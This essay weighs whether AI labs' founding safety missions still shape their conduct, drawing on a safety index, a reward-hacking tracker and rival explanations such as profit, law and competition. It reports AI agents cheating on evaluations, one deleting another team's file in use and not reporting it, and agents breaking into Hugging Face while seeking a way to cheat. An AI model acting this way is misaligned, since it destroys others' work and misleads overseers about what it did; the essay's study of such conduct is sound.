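Employees usually know one lab well and its rivals mostly by reputation, so even honest testimony can't show whether a lab is more careful than the others. Outside assessors can judge several labs by the same standard. If a founding purpose still affects conduct, labs founded to make AI safe should do better by that standard than labs founded for other reasons.

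### The AI Safety Index

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from public documents, test results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas, on a scale where an A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0.

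| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade (late 2025) | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
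| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F | F |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean very little. Its score was 0.02 below the C+ cutoff of 2.3, and the institute still describes the grade as a C+ in its own text. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is more substantial.

OpenAI's grade has improved over a longer period. In the 2024 edition, which covered six companies, Anthropic got a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI therefore gained at least a full grade by late 2025, and during that time it tried to end its nonprofit's control. This doesn't fit the expectation that a lab's safety work declines along with its founding legal form. But the Index relies mainly on what companies publish, so OpenAI's grade may have risen only because it published more.

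The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't check companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a culture of safety. It grades companies partly on their legal structure, so the grades can't cleanly show whether a protective structure leads to better conduct. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's two pauses, its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and its dismissal of three safety researchers.

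The ranking gives imprinting some support. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to make powerful AI safe. DeepMind's founders did too, to some extent, and reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling the lab to Google in 2014. These three labs took the top three places. If founding purpose had no bearing on the grades, three companies named in advance would have a 1 in 84 chance of doing this. However, Elon Musk also cited the dangers of AI when he founded xAI in 2023. If xAI counts as a fourth safety-minded lab, the group holds places 1, 2, 3 and 7, and four companies picked at random would do at least that well in 7 of 126 cases, or about 6%. The result depends on a classification that is easy to adjust after seeing the grades. The top three labs also have more staff and money for safety work than most of the others.

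Changes in the companies' policies are evidence against imprinting. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and that all four had reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. The companies began in different years and for different purposes, yet they changed their policies in the same direction at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause such as competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

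The labs differed in how far they went. Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while xAI promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints". Imprinting could explain these differences in degree, but not why the labs all moved in the same direction.

### How often AI agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan tests the models themselves. On December 1, 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut to a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that the testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team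 was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
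| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as one would expect if those companies' founding purpose still mattered. But Google's best and worst models are 54.8 points apart, while OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's best are only 3.3 points apart. Both Google models have the same origins, so something else must explain most of the gap between them, probably how Google trained each one. One model's score is therefore very weak evidence of how its developer's founding shaped it. Anthropic's rate also varied, from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

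The differences near the top are also uncertain. Plausible rates for Opus 5.5 run from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. Britain's AI Security Institute got a different ranking in July 2026 when it tested older models on hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs, while the rates for three OpenAI models ranged from 11.4% to 14.1%. According to The Decoder, the institute attributed such differences largely to training techniques rather than raw ability. The ranking also depends on the hazard tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions in Gray Swan's test.

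Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a model's release, and OpenAI's model came first in Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers. Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the results for each model and environment. But it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

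Even a perfectly accurate test would not show what OpenAI's reasons were. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation of hacking ability. Any company would want to prevent a repeat, whatever its founders had believed.

### Does money always win?

The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque drew a bleaker conclusion in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute that compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque notes that all three profess nearly the same goal of benefiting humanity. Google's parent is an ordinary company, while the other two have the special structures described earlier, yet Lévesque finds that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

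The argument starts from how much money AI requires. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. The company is therefore under financial pressure, but only its decisions can show whether it gave in to that pressure.

Some decisions fit Lévesque's conclusion well, above all the restructuring that OpenAI's investors demanded. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also recounts leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that ChatGPT would have to generate $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare that it had achieved its goal of AGI. The agreement tied the central term of a contract about Microsoft's rights to profit, but it did not replace OpenAI's mission.

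Other decisions don't fit. One clear exception would refute a claim about "any tensions", and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes close to being one. OpenAI also gave up an October launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A defender of Lévesque could answer that both companies were protecting their reputations, which are worth money. That may be true, but if every sacrifice counts as an investment in reputation, no decision could contradict the theory. A fair test requires specifying counterexamples in advance, such as a lab that withheld a model for a year while rivals sold similar ones and took its customers, or guardians who successfully blocked a valuable release against the chief executive's wishes.

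The comparison also can't separate the effect of legal structure from the effect of needing outside money. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising business, while the two labs with special structures have depended on investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary company with its own money gives way to commercial pressure in 60% of conflicts. If mission guardians lowered that figure by 20 percentage points and dependence on investors raised it by 20, a lab with both would also give way in 60%. Someone comparing the two companies would conclude that guardians made no difference, even though they had offset the effect of depending on investors.

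Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, forecasts that incentives to put mission above profit will weaken further as AI companies go public. The full report appeared on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, so Anthropic's conduct from then on will test this forecast. Lévesque also sees an advantage in a listing, because securities law makes a public company more accountable for what it tells investors. An empty promise about safety, which once carried little risk for a lab, could then lead to a lawsuit.

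### Founders who are still in charge

Besides financial interest, another alternative to imprinting is that the labs are doing what their founders currently want. If so, a lab's conduct should change soon after its founders change their minds. If the founding purpose has instead become an imprint, established routines and committed staff should slow or resist the change.

Anthropic's removal of its general promise to pause fits the first account better. All seven founders were still there, they had come to see a pause by one lab as useless, and the company rewrote its policy without a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The Pentagon dispute fits too, since the founders personally opposed the terms and had the power to refuse them.

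Musk's record at xAI shows that a founder's early beliefs may do little to determine a company's later conduct, since a founder with full control is free to abandon a safety mission. Musk helped found OpenAI partly out of fear of what AI could do, and later sued it, accusing it of betraying its mission. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

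Founder control therefore explains little unless we know what the founders want. Founders also hold most of the votes at Google's parent company and at Meta, and grades for founder-controlled companies range from C+ to F.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, sold the lab to Google but was still its chief executive when the Index came out. The reviewers saw a gap between his public warnings about AI and Google's conduct in politics, and found the company "largely uncooperative on policy". This would be expected if the people who hold power decide the big questions. DeepMind's research and testing still earned it third place, so its founders' concerns may have lasted in the lab's daily work, where Google had less reason to interfere.

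### Customers who pay for reliability

Business customers have their own reasons to want AI agents that don't cheat or leak data. If customers are the main reason labs care about safety, labs should do best on problems customers notice and worst on distant or hidden dangers. A founding mission to prevent catastrophe should produce at least as much effort on distant dangers as on the problems customers notice.

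The results mostly support the explanation based on customer pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates of cheating, but each got only a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers also criticized the companies for paying too little attention to the risks of using new models internally before release, when no customer is affected. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished testing its models only after its own staff had used them widely for a period.

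But existential safety is also the hardest area, and the experts graded it by absolute standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were the only companies that didn't get an F in it. Their lead over the other companies is about as clear in this area as in any other.

This explanation does not fit the differences between companies well. Axios attributes Anthropic's commercial lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Those customers should care most about reliability, yet OpenAI's models cheated less than Anthropic's. Google also sells to businesses, and it still released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Buyers of cheap models may tolerate more cheating, but OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1% of runs.

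### Regulation and lawsuits

If labs are careful because of the law, labs under the same rules should become more alike, and their policies should change around legal deadlines. Imprinting instead predicts that labs with different founders will stay different, even under the same rules.

The timing of safety frameworks fits the legal explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta and xAI have no safety mission comparable to Anthropic's, so it is hard to credit their founders for these frameworks. Governments can also intervene directly. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. Such an order gives a lab a strong reason to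 be cautious about its next release.

Rules have not been enough by themselves. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI law anywhere, and it came last. Legal pressure also can't explain why Anthropic refused its own government's terms, since a company that mainly wanted to avoid legal trouble would have accepted them.

### Competition for staff

Labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. If this competition drives a lab's conduct, the lab should concede more to its staff when they are hard to replace than when they are easy to replace, whereas conduct that comes from imprinting should not depend on the job market.

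In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power against the directors responsible for the mission. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* presents Sam Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its commitments. His return is also evidence that a powerful workforce protects a mission only if enough employees put the mission first. The need to keep researchers could help explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which many of its staff would have disliked.

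xAI recruited capable researchers without a strong safety program, so some of the people in this market evidently don't demand one. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is also hard to square with the idea that it dares not upset such staff, unless it regarded them as replaceable.

### Public relations

A lab that wants to look safe can be expected to put most of its safety effort where the public can see it. It would publicize its commitments but not the changes that weaken them, and it would promise more than it does. A founding imprint should also influence decisions that outsiders never hear about.

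The reviewers found that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial and political conduct. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than others despite marginal differences on the largest risks. In early summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of advanced AI, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. A lab gives up almost nothing by endorsing such a pause, because it will probably never have to carry it out.

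The Index adds to the pressure on labs to look safe. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the Index's aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", to counter competition that rewards profit. If this works, a lab's grade will improve because the lab wants a better grade, and the Index will become weaker evidence of the founders' lasting influence on the lab.

Public relations can't explain all of the two companies' conduct. Anthropic publicly withdrew its best-known safety promise and took the criticism, when it could have kept the promise on paper and quietly ignored it. OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs increased the computing those runs needed by about 20%, and most of that monitoring happens out of public view.

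### The limits of a two-lab test

These six rival explanations can all be partly right, and two labs are too few to separate them. An observer can nearly always find some combination that fits both.

OpenAI and Anthropic aren't independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took its methods with them, and the two companies now compete for the same customers and staff. If both keep their safety missions, the reason could be a belief their founders held in common before 2021 or the market in which both companies have competed since. The comparison also leaves out safety-minded labs that failed or stayed small.

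Both companies are also very young. Imprinting is a claim about features that last for decades, and over a few years a lasting imprint looks much like a fading one. Suppose a safety-minded founding initially adds one point to a company's score on the Index. After a few years, it would be hard to tell whether that effect was losing 1% of its strength each year or 5%.

| Years since founding | Advantage left if it fades by 1% a year | Advantage left if it fades by 5% a year |
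|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

At Anthropic's age, the two versions differ by 0.18 points, less than the step from a C to a C+. At OpenAI's age, they differ by about one step, which a change of reviewers could also produce. After fifty years, the difference would be obvious.

Time alone won't make an imprint identifiable while founders remain in charge. To identify one, an observer has to compare what an organization does with what its leaders would choose if they were starting afresh. A founder who wanted caution in 2021 and still wants it now would make the same choice either way, so the organization's conduct looks the same whether it has absorbed the founder's purpose or is following orders. OpenAI is only slightly more informative than Anthropic, because founders still hold its two top jobs.

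An observer could learn more if founders and the rest of their organization disagreed. If Anthropic's founders ordered staff to skip a safety review and the staff refused, that would show the founding purpose had spread beyond the founders. An observer would also learn something if new leaders with no history at the company kept an expensive safety rule they were free to drop. Neither has happened publicly at Anthropic, where the founders are still in charge.
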